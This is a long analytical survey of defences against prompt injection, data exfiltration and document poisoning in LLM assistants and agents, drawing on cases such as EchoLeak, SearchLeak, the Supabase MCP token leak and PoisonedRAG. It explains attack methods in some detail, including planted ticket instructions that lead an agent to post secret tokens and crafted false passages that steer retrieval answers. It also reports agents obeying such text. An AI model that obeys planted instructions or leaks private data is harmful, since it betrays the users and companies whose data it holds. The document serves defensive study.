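If Microsoft had kept email from outside the company out of the index that Copilot searches, EchoLeak in the form Aim demonstrated would have been impossible, because the model would never have read the attacker's text. But attackers could still reach Copilot through shared documents or through colleagues' messages that quote an outside email. Excluding outside email would therefore make theft through planted text harder but not impossible, unless the software also tracked where every passage came from, as information-flow control does. Employees would lose a good deal, because they could no longer ask Copilot what a customer wrote last week.

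Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which Copilot searches internal material by default, adds outside material only when the user asks for it, and doesn't mix the two in one answer. This works only if private files also stay out of any session that contains outside text. Even an attacker who controls the whole output can then send out only what the session holds. The attacker can't steal the files if the model can't search for more and the session starts empty, without the earlier conversation or the names that Copilot loads in advance. The user would lose any task that needs both sources, such as checking a supplier's quote against the company's contract.

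A weaker version of the same choice excludes only the most sensitive files. Microsoft lets companies label documents and stop Copilot from summarising the labelled ones. This protects sensitive documents if they are labelled correctly, but leaves everything else exposed.

Blocking the automatic loading of outside content takes the least away from the user. If the chat window loads nothing from addresses in an answer, the zero-click theft is impossible. The one-click version still works unless the window also shows outside links as plain text. That makes theft harder, but the employee could still follow an instruction in the answer to copy an address into the browser. The employee loses outside images and, if links become plain text, clickable links to web sources.

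Microsoft's list of approved sites, which let Copilot display images from Microsoft's own services, was a looser form of this design. The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, and several of them cover every site under a domain. The list removes the threat only if no site it covers forwards requests to an attacker or lets an attacker read what arrives there. Checking this once isn't enough, because the services change.

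Reddy and Gujral rate eight possible measures against each step of EchoLeak. They expect four to stop the zero-click theft: lists of permitted addresses, a strict policy on what the page may load, a proxy that accepts only signed media requests, and human approval. They expect the other four to fail: tagging outside text, checking the format of answers, monitoring outgoing data, and separating internal from outside sources. The last rating conflicts with their statement elsewhere in the paper that EchoLeak "fails by design" if outside email is never used to answer questions about internal projects. The ratings come from reasoning rather than experiments, so no test result settles the conflict.

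### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a system is vulnerable to such thefts if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack, and says that vendors usually fixed them by blocking external communication. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection that runs to August 2026, Willison repeatedly calls external communication the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes this approach by limiting ChatGPT's outgoing requests.

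Willison wants to remove one of the three because he doesn't trust filters to catch every attack. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

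Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the following properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is a bot that manages email. Without [A], the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. Without [B], it runs in an environment that holds nothing sensitive. Without unrestricted [C], it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

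The two rules differ on agents that can do damage without sending data out, as in these three examples.

| An agent that reads strangers' messages and also | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| reads private files and can send messages anywhere | Forbids it | Forbids it without supervision |
| can alter company records but can't send anything out | Doesn't cover it | Forbids it without supervision |
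| can post on a public website but has no private data or sensitive access | Doesn't cover it | Allows it |

Meta's rule is broader because it covers damage as well as theft. It is also more permissive in some ways, because an agent may have all three properties if a person supervises it, and it may change properties during a session. For example, it could read the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because an attacker's text from the web would still be in the model's input.

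Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes but soon added a reservation about Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. He pointed out that this combination can do harm even without private data, and he quoted that reservation in the discussion thread *New prompt injection papers* (2025). For example, the agent in the last row of the table could fill the website with fraudulent links.

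Human approval only reduces the threat, as Meta acknowledges. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the result to support an automatic alternative that it sells, and the testers were approving a coding agent's commands rather than emails. Still, the refusal rate is low enough to make approval a poor substitute for removing a property.

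### Attacks with only two of the properties

In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, called both rules "helpful heuristics" for limiting damage but not complete defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present, but the article doesn't identify that research.

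Whether the objection succeeds depends on the harm. When a theft of private data seems to need only two of the properties, the designers have probably overlooked the third. Outbound channels are easy to overlook because almost anything an attacker can observe will carry information. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a tool whose use has a visible effect, so the model reveals one bit by calling it or not calling it.

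Anthropic's Claude assistant had a tool that could not open web addresses that the model made up, but could follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, so that the model could spell out private facts by choosing which links to follow. Each choice among 26 links conveys $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer browse from one page to the next in this way.

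Fogel is clearly right about harms other than theft. Even if Copilot could not send any data out, an outsider's email could still make it give a false answer, such as the wrong delivery date or bank account for a supplier. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a finance director asks an assistant to compare suppliers of cloud computing. Weeks earlier, the director had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and that click had manipulated the assistant into favouring one supplier. The company commits millions to that supplier on the assistant's advice, without any private data leaving the company.

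An agent that can write to the company's systems can also damage records. It might replace the supplier's account number in the payments database, and the error would mislead people who never use the assistant. The Rule of Two covers this if the database counts as a sensitive system. Neither rule covers the false answer, which Meta explicitly leaves out as a less serious outcome. To prevent it, the designers would have to stop untrusted text from influencing the answer, which isn't possible for an assistant that summarises email.

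### What Microsoft guarantees, and the flaws of 2026

Microsoft's own account of its defences, from July 2025, draws nearly the same line as the test for removal. It calls defences that rule out a particular attack deterministic and the rest probabilistic. It counts the following as probabilistic:

- standing instructions that warn the model about outside text;
- Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it apart;
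- Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks.

The deterministic defences are access controls, including labels that keep documents away from Copilot, and software that blocks known ways of sending data out. Microsoft says that after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to steal data through images, it blocked the method and looked for variants. Where neither kind of defence is enough, Microsoft asks for the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

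The guarantee for outbound channels covers only the methods that Microsoft has found and blocked. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that one click on a link could expose emails, security codes and confidential files. According to TechRadar, the attackers got past the restrictions on outside content through a Bing service that could be made to send requests for them. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had repaired the Teams route, but a year later there was still a similar one through another approved service.

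TechRadar says Microsoft rated SearchLeak's severity 10 out of 10, while Expert Insights says Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim has to click. The CVSS formula gives 6.5 if we take the 7.5 scoring of EchoLeak and change only the entry for user interaction.

Willison describes how lists of approved sites have failed at other companies. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, was allowed to send data to Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker with an account could collect the stolen files.

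Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork had a different weakness. It asks for permission before sending an email or Teams message, except when the recipient is the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how an attacker could use this exception to steal files. The user uploads a file of instructions found online that includes five lines from the attacker. The agent then sends the user a message with an external image, whose address contains download links for the user's files. When the user opens the message, the mail or chat program requests the image, which sends the links to the attacker.

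This is the fixed-recipient email summariser from earlier, except that the program displaying the message fetches outside content, contrary to the earlier assumption. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, though five is a small number. When PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7 instead of letting Copilot choose between it and a weaker model, the agent leaked more documents.

PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring, regards the theft as a risk of the product's design rather than a bug. Ending the approval exemption for messages to oneself would make the user approve each one, which would reduce the threat but not remove it. Stripping outside images from the agent's messages would remove this route with little disruption. PromptArmor also describes a more disruptive measure that administrators can take themselves, which is to block downloads for chosen sites or labels.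 This makes the download links useless, but employees then can't print or sync those files or open them in Word or Excel.

Copilot Cowork had a separate flaw similar to the one involving the Teams service. The agent runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to outside networks. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026) reports that a file-transfer service outside the sandbox would fetch any address the sandboxed code supplied. PromptArmor told Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had closed this route out of the sandbox.

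## User trust: a support assistant with administrator rights

The EchoLeak attacker could steal only what the victim's account could access. The damage from such an attack therefore depends on whose rights the assistant uses. In a mid-2025 demonstration, the assistant had a developer's rights to a whole database.

The security firm General Analysis built a customer-support system on Supabase, a database service for app developers. The developer in the scenario used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes MCP as an open protocol, led by Anthropic, for connecting language models to outside data sources and tools.

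Supabase supports row-level security, which means rules inside the database that determine, row by row, who can read or change what. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists the three parties in the demonstration and their rights:

- The customer fills in a public form and can only create their own ticket and messages.
- The human support agent can read and answer tickets but can't open sensitive tables.
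- The developer's AI agent connects with a key called `service_role`, which is exempt from the row-level rules and can run any command on any table.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the attacker's ticket. In it, the attacker addresses Cursor's agent by name and tells it to read the table `integration_tokens`, which holds secret strings for connecting to other services, and to add the contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer later asks the agent to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the planted text, fetches the tokens and writes them into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. One MCP connection supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the data left through the ticket.

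Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that this set-up exposes data, but says there were no reports of a customer losing data this way. It disputes the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, saying that the rules stay in force but an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The two sides mostly disagree about wording, since the rules still applied to the customer and the support agent but not to the holder of the `service_role` key.

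### The confused deputy

Pomerium calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges acts on the request of someone with low ones. The customer had no permission to read the token table, but the agent turned a sentence the customer wrote into a query under the developer's key. The key was valid, so the database returned the rows, and as Pomerium notes, nobody violated a database permission.

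Ordinary programs can avoid the problem by recording who made each request and passing that identity along with it. This is harder with a language model, because it receives the developer's question and the customer's ticket as one stream of text. The query it then writes doesn't show which of the two people prompted it.

Supabase had tried to make the agent harder to mislead. It wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, tested the warning on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers. Supabase said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

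Restricting the agent's access works better. Supabase offers a read-only mode, which Willison points out stops the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. The agent can still read them, so the attacker needs only another way to get them out, and Supabase says that prompt injection remains the main concern in this mode. Its chief advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live database of real customers' records. An agent that can open only a test database of invented records can't leak real ones, but it also can't help with a real ticket. Supabase also concedes that many people who build apps by instructing an AI have no test database and develop directly on the live one.

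### Who can talk to the assistant

Suppose a company offers an assistant with administrator rights to other people as well as to its developer.

| Who can talk to it | What they could get through it | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of all the data, working alone | Nothing they can't already read | They have nothing to gain. |
| A vetted employee | Colleagues' and customers' records | The company knows who they are and can dismiss or sue them. |
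| A paying customer | Every other customer's records | The company can close the account, but the attacker can open another. |
| An anonymous visitor | Every customer's records | Very little, and they can try as often as they like. |

CVSS captures part of this difference. For example, a flaw might let someone read everything over the network, with an easy attack, no help from a victim, an unchanged scope and no other harm. It scores 7.5 if the attacker needs no account, 6.5 if they need an ordinary one, and 4.9 if they need an administrator's. But the score is 6.5 whether the ordinary account belongs to an employee or a customer, although the company has vetted only the employee.

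The severity of an attack depends less on how far the company trusts a user than on whether that user can reach anyone else's data. A visitor who gets a support bot to ignore its instructions and write poetry disrupts only their own session. The company pays for the computing and may look foolish, but its other customers lose nothing. If the bot has administrator rights, the same trick can get the visitor other people's records.

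In the Supabase demonstration, the developer was the agent's only user and the attacker never talked to the agent, so vetting the users would not have helped.

### Letting the database decide

The alternative is for the assistant to take on the identity of the person who is asking:

1. The user signs in, and the application, not the model, establishes who they are.
2. The user asks a question, and the model writes a database query.
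3. The application sends the query to the database with the user's credentials, which the model can't change.
4. The database applies that user's permissions and returns only the rows they may read.
5. The application adds those rows to the model's input, and the model writes the answer.

This example has two users, a customer called Ben and a developer called Dana, and three records. Record 1 is Ben's support ticket, record 2 is another customer's ticket, which includes her home address, and record 3 is the access token for the company's payment service. Ben is allowed to read only record 1, and Dana is allowed to read all three.

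Ben tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and show him every record. If the model obeys, it writes a query for all three. The database returns all of them if the query runs with administrator rights, but only record 1 if it runs with Ben's rights. Rewording the request doesn't help him in the second case, because records 2 and 3 never reach the model.

This stops the assistant from leaking records that the requester isn't allowed to read, provided that the requester's identity comes from the login. If the model supplied the user's name as part of the query, Ben could get it to supply Dana's. The application must also keep sessions separate, because a shared memory or a stored answer could carry record 3 from Dana's session into Ben's.

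In September 2026 guidance reported by Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS specialists who advise this kind of filtering tell companies to use their existing permission system. They reject the common shortcut of listing each user's permissions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because a user can write prompts that make the model ignore the list. They also recommend that a policy engine check every tool call and refuse any that no rule permits. This check covers changes as well as reading, so it could stop Ben's session from editing the other customer's ticket.

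Supabase has announced plans for an MCP server that uses the permissions and row-level rules a developer has already written, and for access tokens limited to particular tools and data.

Per-user permissions don't stop users from misusing records they are allowed to read. A support agent with access to every ticket can ask the assistant for a list of customers who mentioned living alone, and the permission check allows every result. Reading the tickets by hand would have taken weeks. A daily limit on the number of records would slow this down, but it would also hinder legitimate work.

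The database also enforces permissions that were set by mistake. If someone accidentally shares a payroll file with the whole company, the file may go unnoticed in an obscure folder for years. With an assistant, the first employee who asks about salaries will find it. A company may therefore have to correct its permissions before it turns the assistant on.

### When a privileged user reads a stranger's text

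Suppose Ben plants the instruction from the demonstration in his ticket, and Dana asks the assistant about the ticket. The query runs with Dana's rights, which cover the payment token, so the attack works as it did with the `service_role` key. Per-user permissions would have stopped the Supabase attack if the human support agent had asked the assistant, but not if the developer's own account could read the tokens.

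One remedy is for Dana to open tickets only in a session with the support role, which has fewer rights than she does. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a rebuilt version of the case with separate limits for each role, where the same attack failed. Tansive is itself the tool that enforces those limits. Such a design can also bar the role that can read secrets from reading anything a customer wrote.

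A more general rule comes from Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They work at Microsoft, and propose that the software should check the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction before it gives the model any content. For Ben and Dana, the three policies give these results:

| Session | Records available with administrator rights | With the rights of the person asking | With the rights shared by everyone involved |
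|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks about his own ticket | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dana asks about Ben's ticket | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the need for the rule with an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to look up Project X's revenue, in millions, and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd in the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob. A filter that scans outgoing mail for financial data would probably miss the leak too.

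Under their rule, the assistant may use only material that both Alice and Bob can read. If Alice copies in Charlie, he must be able to read it too. For anything else, the software must either get Alice's explicit consent or leave the material out. Leaving it out prevents the theft because the revenue figure never reaches the model.

However, the rule makes the assistant less useful. Alice's calendar is presumably private too, so the assistant couldn't propose a free day to Bob without asking her first. Asking for her consent, like any human approval, also reduces the threat without removing it. It is still a better safeguard than having her review the draft, because she is much more likely to be suspicious of a request to use the Project X figures in a reply to Bob than of a date in May.

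### Data in the weights

All of these designs depend on a check between the stored records and the model. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a company's own documents, leaves no place for that check. The documents' content becomes part of the model's weights, so the model can answer a question without querying a database that could apply permissions. For example, Bhatt and colleagues describe how a model fine-tuned on personnel records could reveal pay policies to an employee outside the personnel department. The model might paraphrase the policies, so a search for copied passages wouldn't catch every leak.

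Companies still fine-tune models because fine-tuning can teach a model a field's vocabulary and habits better than retrieval does, and it shortens the input needed for each question. Bhatt and colleagues would let someone use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Suppose a company has a handbook that everyone can read, a price plan open to sales and finance, and a payroll file open only to finance. Only finance could use a model trained on all three, so a model for the whole company would have to be trained on the handbook alone.

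To choose between such options, they treat the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, users on the other, and a line wherever a user may read a document. A safe choice is a biclique, a set of documents and a set of users in which every user has a line to every document. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Their shortcut starts from each existing permission list, collects the documents open to everyone on it, and then adds any other users who can read all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on company data.

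The rule removes the threat if the permissions are right, because even if the model reproduced its fine-tuning data word for word, users would see only what they could already open themselves. But Bhatt and colleagues point out that permissions can be wrong and that they change. If an employee loses access to a single document, the company has to either block that employee from using the model or train a new one without the document.

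Several teams have tried to serve people with different permissions from one model. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) divide the training data into security domains, which are groups of records that require the same credentials. For each domain, they train a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original model's weights stay frozen. When a user asks a question, ordinary software identifies the user and activates only the adapters for that user's domains. Data from a forbidden domain has affected only weights that are switched off, so no wording of the question can extract it.

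They tested this on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. To check the separation, they had a simulated auditor try to tell the active domain's training text from that of other domains, using the model's responses. The auditor scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score is good here because it shows that each adapter holds knowledge the others lack. On the fifth dataset, which the team had split into artificial domains with very similar contents, scores ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. Enforcing access through the prompt instead was ineffective.

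Users who have access to several domains are harder to handle. A larger fall in accuracy when the software activates the wrong adapter suggests that the right one has learned more. For users with two domains in a dataset of factual questions, the larger model's accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when a single adapter had learned both domains together. With two separate adapters, the drop was only 20 points when they ran side by side and 18 when the team merged them, because they interfered with each other and gave poorer answers even to authorised users. Training an adapter for every combination avoids this interference, but ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer, but they say their method doesn't suit deep hierarchies of permissions.

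In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) build the choice of adapter into the model. They train one adapter on the raw data and another on a copy with the personal details masked. An authorised prompt begins with a secret key, which the system treats as a single token, and a small network picks the adapter from the model's internal state at that position. In these models the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so nothing later in the prompt can change the choice. The network picked the right adapter in 100% of their tests.

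This design prevents prompt injection from switching adapters, as long as the network rejects every other token that could replace the key. Someone who steals a key can use the raw adapter until the company revokes the key, and the design doesn't protect against authorised insiders. For users without a key, it reduces the leakage of personal data but doesn't eliminate it, because the masking software may miss names and addresses in the training data.

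*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against dividing up the weights, on the grounds that privileged knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. It proposes steering the model's internal activations according to the user's permissions. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues instead add subtle signals based on the user's identity to each query, and train the model to give sensitive answers only when the signals indicate an authorised user. Both methods may be more flexible than adapters, but they leave the forbidden knowledge in the weights that produce the answer, so they reduce the threat without removing it.

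There is some evidence that weights can be divided more cleanly than this objection implies. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with a shared core and small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They aimed to restrict dangerous abilities rather than confidential records. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as one that had never seen the material. Training the modular model took a fifth as much compute as training five separately filtered models. Unlike LoRA adapters, the modules worked well in combination.

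The method still worked when some labels were missing. When the team labelled only half of the training data, the model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. For a model trained on filtered data, the figure was 85%, because the filter missed the unlabelled half of the forbidden text. The largest model had five billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

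Their method gives a weaker guarantee for confidential records than separate adapters do. In the main experiment, each batch of specialist text had a 50% chance of also updating the shared core, which stays active for everyone. That may not matter for virology, which takes a lot of text to learn, but a single batch could leave a trace of someone's salary in the core. A company with different rules for individual records is better off keeping them in a database, where permission changes take effect at the next query.

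## Poisoned document collections: a guarantee with a numerical limit

Read permissions limit what a user can retrieve from a document collection, but they don't stop an attacker from adding a false document. A false document can change an assistant's answers without containing any instruction, so training the model to ignore planted commands is little help. For example, if a page on the company wiki gives a false bank account number for a supplier, an assistant that answers from retrieved pages will probably repeat it.

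### Writing a text that the system finds and repeats

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for creating such texts. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". For the attack to work, the retriever (the software that searches the collection) must rank the poisoned text among the few passages it gives the model, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

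The text has two parts, one for each condition. For the second condition, GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, in this case a short news item about Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. The attacker checks that a model gives the false answer when given the passage, and asks GPT-4 for another if it doesn't. This took fewer than three tries on average. For the first condition, the attacker puts the question in front of the passage, because retrievers select texts similar to the question. The attacker doesn't need access to the retriever, the system's model or the rest of the collection.

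Zou and colleagues tested this on 100 questions, with five poisoned texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages for each question and gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Each poisoned text combined the question with a false passage. Using only the false passage lowered the success rate to 69%, because the retriever often missed it. Using only the question lowered it to 3%, even though the retriever always found it.

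The 97% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the test used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and a new set of questions, and it succeeded 62% of the time. The rate fell to 11% when they added more passages with the correct answer to the collection, and to 3% when they added still more. For most questions, the original collection yields only one correct passage, so the poisoned texts have little competition.

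Other attacks depend less on outnumbering the correct passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and makes that text as persuasive as possible. One variant succeeded 88% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' original collection, and still 50% and 20% of the time in the two larger ones. All ten models they tested were vulnerable, although Claude resisted much better than the rest. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

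### Who can write to the collection

The simplest defence is to keep the attacker's text out of the collection. How far a company can do this depends on where the documents come from.

| Collection | Who can add text | How to restrict it | What still gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open web | Anyone who can publish a page | Search only chosen sites | Comments and hacked pages on those sites |
| A public wiki | Almost anyone | Use a saved copy of reviewed pages | False edits that the reviewers missed |
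| An internal wiki | Employees and contractors | Let only a few people edit | Insiders' edits, pasted emails and suppliers' documents |
| A signed archive | Holders of approved signing keys | Reject every file without a valid signature | False or copied text in a file that a key holder signs |

Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, far more than the few this attack needs.

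The signed archive removes the threat of an outsider adding a document. Ordinary software checks each document's signature before adding it to the collection, so nothing the model outputs can let an unsigned file in. This assumes that nobody steals a signing key and that the assistant searches only the archive. The company loses access to outside information unless someone reviews and signs it, and the archive will often be out of date.

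Imported text can bring the threat back, because a signature shows who filed a document but not who wrote each sentence in it. A clerk who signs and files a supplier's letter also files any false claims in the letter. An assistant that saves summaries of incoming email to an internal wiki does the same with no person involved. Insiders also remain a threat, though the company can trace a signed document to its signer.

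### Ten separate answers and a vote

A web search assistant can't close its collection to outsiders. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a design for such systems, called RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. An ordinary system puts all ten retrieved passages into one input, so one hostile passage can change what the model does with the other nine. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so a hostile passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The system then combines the ten answers by a fixed rule.

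For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose seven passages lead the model to answer A, two lead it to answer B, and one doesn't help, so the model abstains on that one. The attacker replaces $k$ of the passages that support A with passages that support B.

| Passages replaced ($k$) | Votes for A ($7-k$) | Votes for B ($2+k$) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
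| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

After $k$ replacements, A wins as long as $7-k > 2+k$, so it survives two replacements but not three. The wording of the hostile passages doesn't matter, because each one can at most move one vote from A to B. Even a unanimous vote for A survives only four replacements, since $10-k > k$ fails at $k = 5$.

An attacker who can add passages but can't choose which ones they replace is weaker than one who can choose. New passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, which may not support A. If the three lowest-ranked passages are the two for B and the one counted as an abstention, adding three hostile passages only changes the vote to 7–3.

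The guarantee against two replacements has several assumptions:

- The attacker controls at most two of the ten retrieved passages.
- The model reads each passage in a separate call with no shared memory, and has no tools that a planted instruction could trigger.
- Ordinary code counts the votes, one per passage.
- The model always gives the same answer to the same passage, so the developer has to turn off random sampling.

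Even then, the vote protects only the majority's answer, which is wrong if most honest pages are wrong.

### A bounded certificate and full removal

The fixed-recipient email summariser described earlier keeps stolen text from going to an outside address, however many hostile emails arrive. The vote withstands up to two hostile passages but can fail with three. An attacker gains nothing by rewriting the same two passages, however many times they do it, but they can try to get a third into the results, and the vote does nothing to prevent that.

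The limit also varies by question. A 7–2 majority tolerates two replacements, while a 5–4 majority tolerates none, so an attacker can look for questions where the honest sources disagree.

The vote fails the strict form of the test for removal, because an attacker who controlled everything the model writes would control all ten votes. It passes only if the attacker controls just the answers the model produces from the attacker's own passages, and the number of those passages stays within the limit.

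### How much the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes. The figures below are for Llama 2, with one added hostile passage among ten. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last row is another model's rating out of 100.

| Task | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
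|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (RealtimeQA) | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The experiments used only 100 questions per task and 50 biographies, so differences of a few points mean little. The certificate is also weaker against an attacker who can replace any passage. With another small model, Mistral 7B, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 71% against an added passage and 59% against a replaced one. Certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three hostile passages out of ten and fell to zero with five, as it must when half the passages in the vote are hostile.

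Short answers are harder to certify because the software can't simply count them. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For the last three rows of the table, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages.

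Suppose a keyword must appear in two answers to survive. A single poisoned passage can't add a new word like "Fuji" or remove a word that appears in two answers from clean passages. But it can determine whether a word that appears in only one of those answers survives. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues generate the final answer for every combination of these words and take the worst result. If there are too many combinations to check, they count the question as uncertified.

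A second method adds up the model's next-token probabilities from the separate calls and picks the token with the highest total. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one hostile passage can change the gap between the top two totals by at most 1. If the gap is small, the software can fall back on the token the model would choose without any passages. The method keeps more detail in long answers. In its more accurate setting, it scored 70.6 for biographies without an attack, though the certified score fell to about 39.

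Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and RobustRAG did much better than that against the attacks Xiang and colleagues tried. On the short-answer RealtimeQA questions, PoisonedRAG-style false texts cut the ordinary system's accuracy to 9%, and planted instructions cut it to 1%. RobustRAG with keywords stayed at 64% under both. A better attack that adds one passage could lower that figure, but not below the certified 34%.

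RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as the ordinary system. Each call reads only one passage, which keeps the slowdown below tenfold.

Certification requires the correct answer and the uncorrupted passages, so developers can do it only in advance, on test questions. In a live system, the vote margin can still be enough to rule out a changed winner. If answer A beats answer B by 7–2, two hostile passages can't have changed the winner, because moving both of their votes from A to B would leave A ahead by 5–4.

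### Questions that need several passages

RobustRAG's separate calls will mostly abstain or guess when no single passage answers the question. For example, finding out who was prime minister when a certain novelist was born may require one passage that gives the novelist's year of birth and another that lists the prime ministers by year. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each.

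The model can also read passages in small groups. Groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy that Mistral had with the probability method on short answers. But ten passages make only four such groups, so two hostile passages in different groups can tie the vote.

### Attackers who fill the results

The guarantee holds only if the number of hostile passages the system retrieves stays within the limit, and the majority vote does not affect which passages are retrieved. In the original PoisonedRAG test, 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's, far more than any majority vote can withstand. Zhang and colleagues ran RobustRAG against this attack on five retrieved passages. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 31%, but the system answered only 43% of the questions correctly. TrustRAG, a defence that includes filtering out suspicious passages, did better in the same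 test, with 5% attack success and 68% accuracy, though these measured rates are not guaranteed.

Xiang and colleagues argue that attackers will rarely control many results in a web search, because they would have to push several pages to the top. This is plausible for popular questions but less so for obscure ones with few good pages. In a collection that anyone can edit, an attacker can just add more texts. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend adding defences at the retrieval stage. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes defences of this kind.

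*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the search ranking, on the grounds that attackers find the top positions hardest to reach. The model again answers from each passage separately. A second, smaller model then marks which answers contradict each other, and the software selects the largest set of passages without a contradiction, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie. The main model then reads the selected passages together, which helps with long answers. With GPT-4o-mini, an injection into the lowest-ranked passage lowered the score for biographies from 80 to 79 out of 100, compared with a drop from 81 to 10 for an ordinary system. RobustRAG scored 61 both with and without the injection, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because it used the keyword method instead of the one for longer answers.

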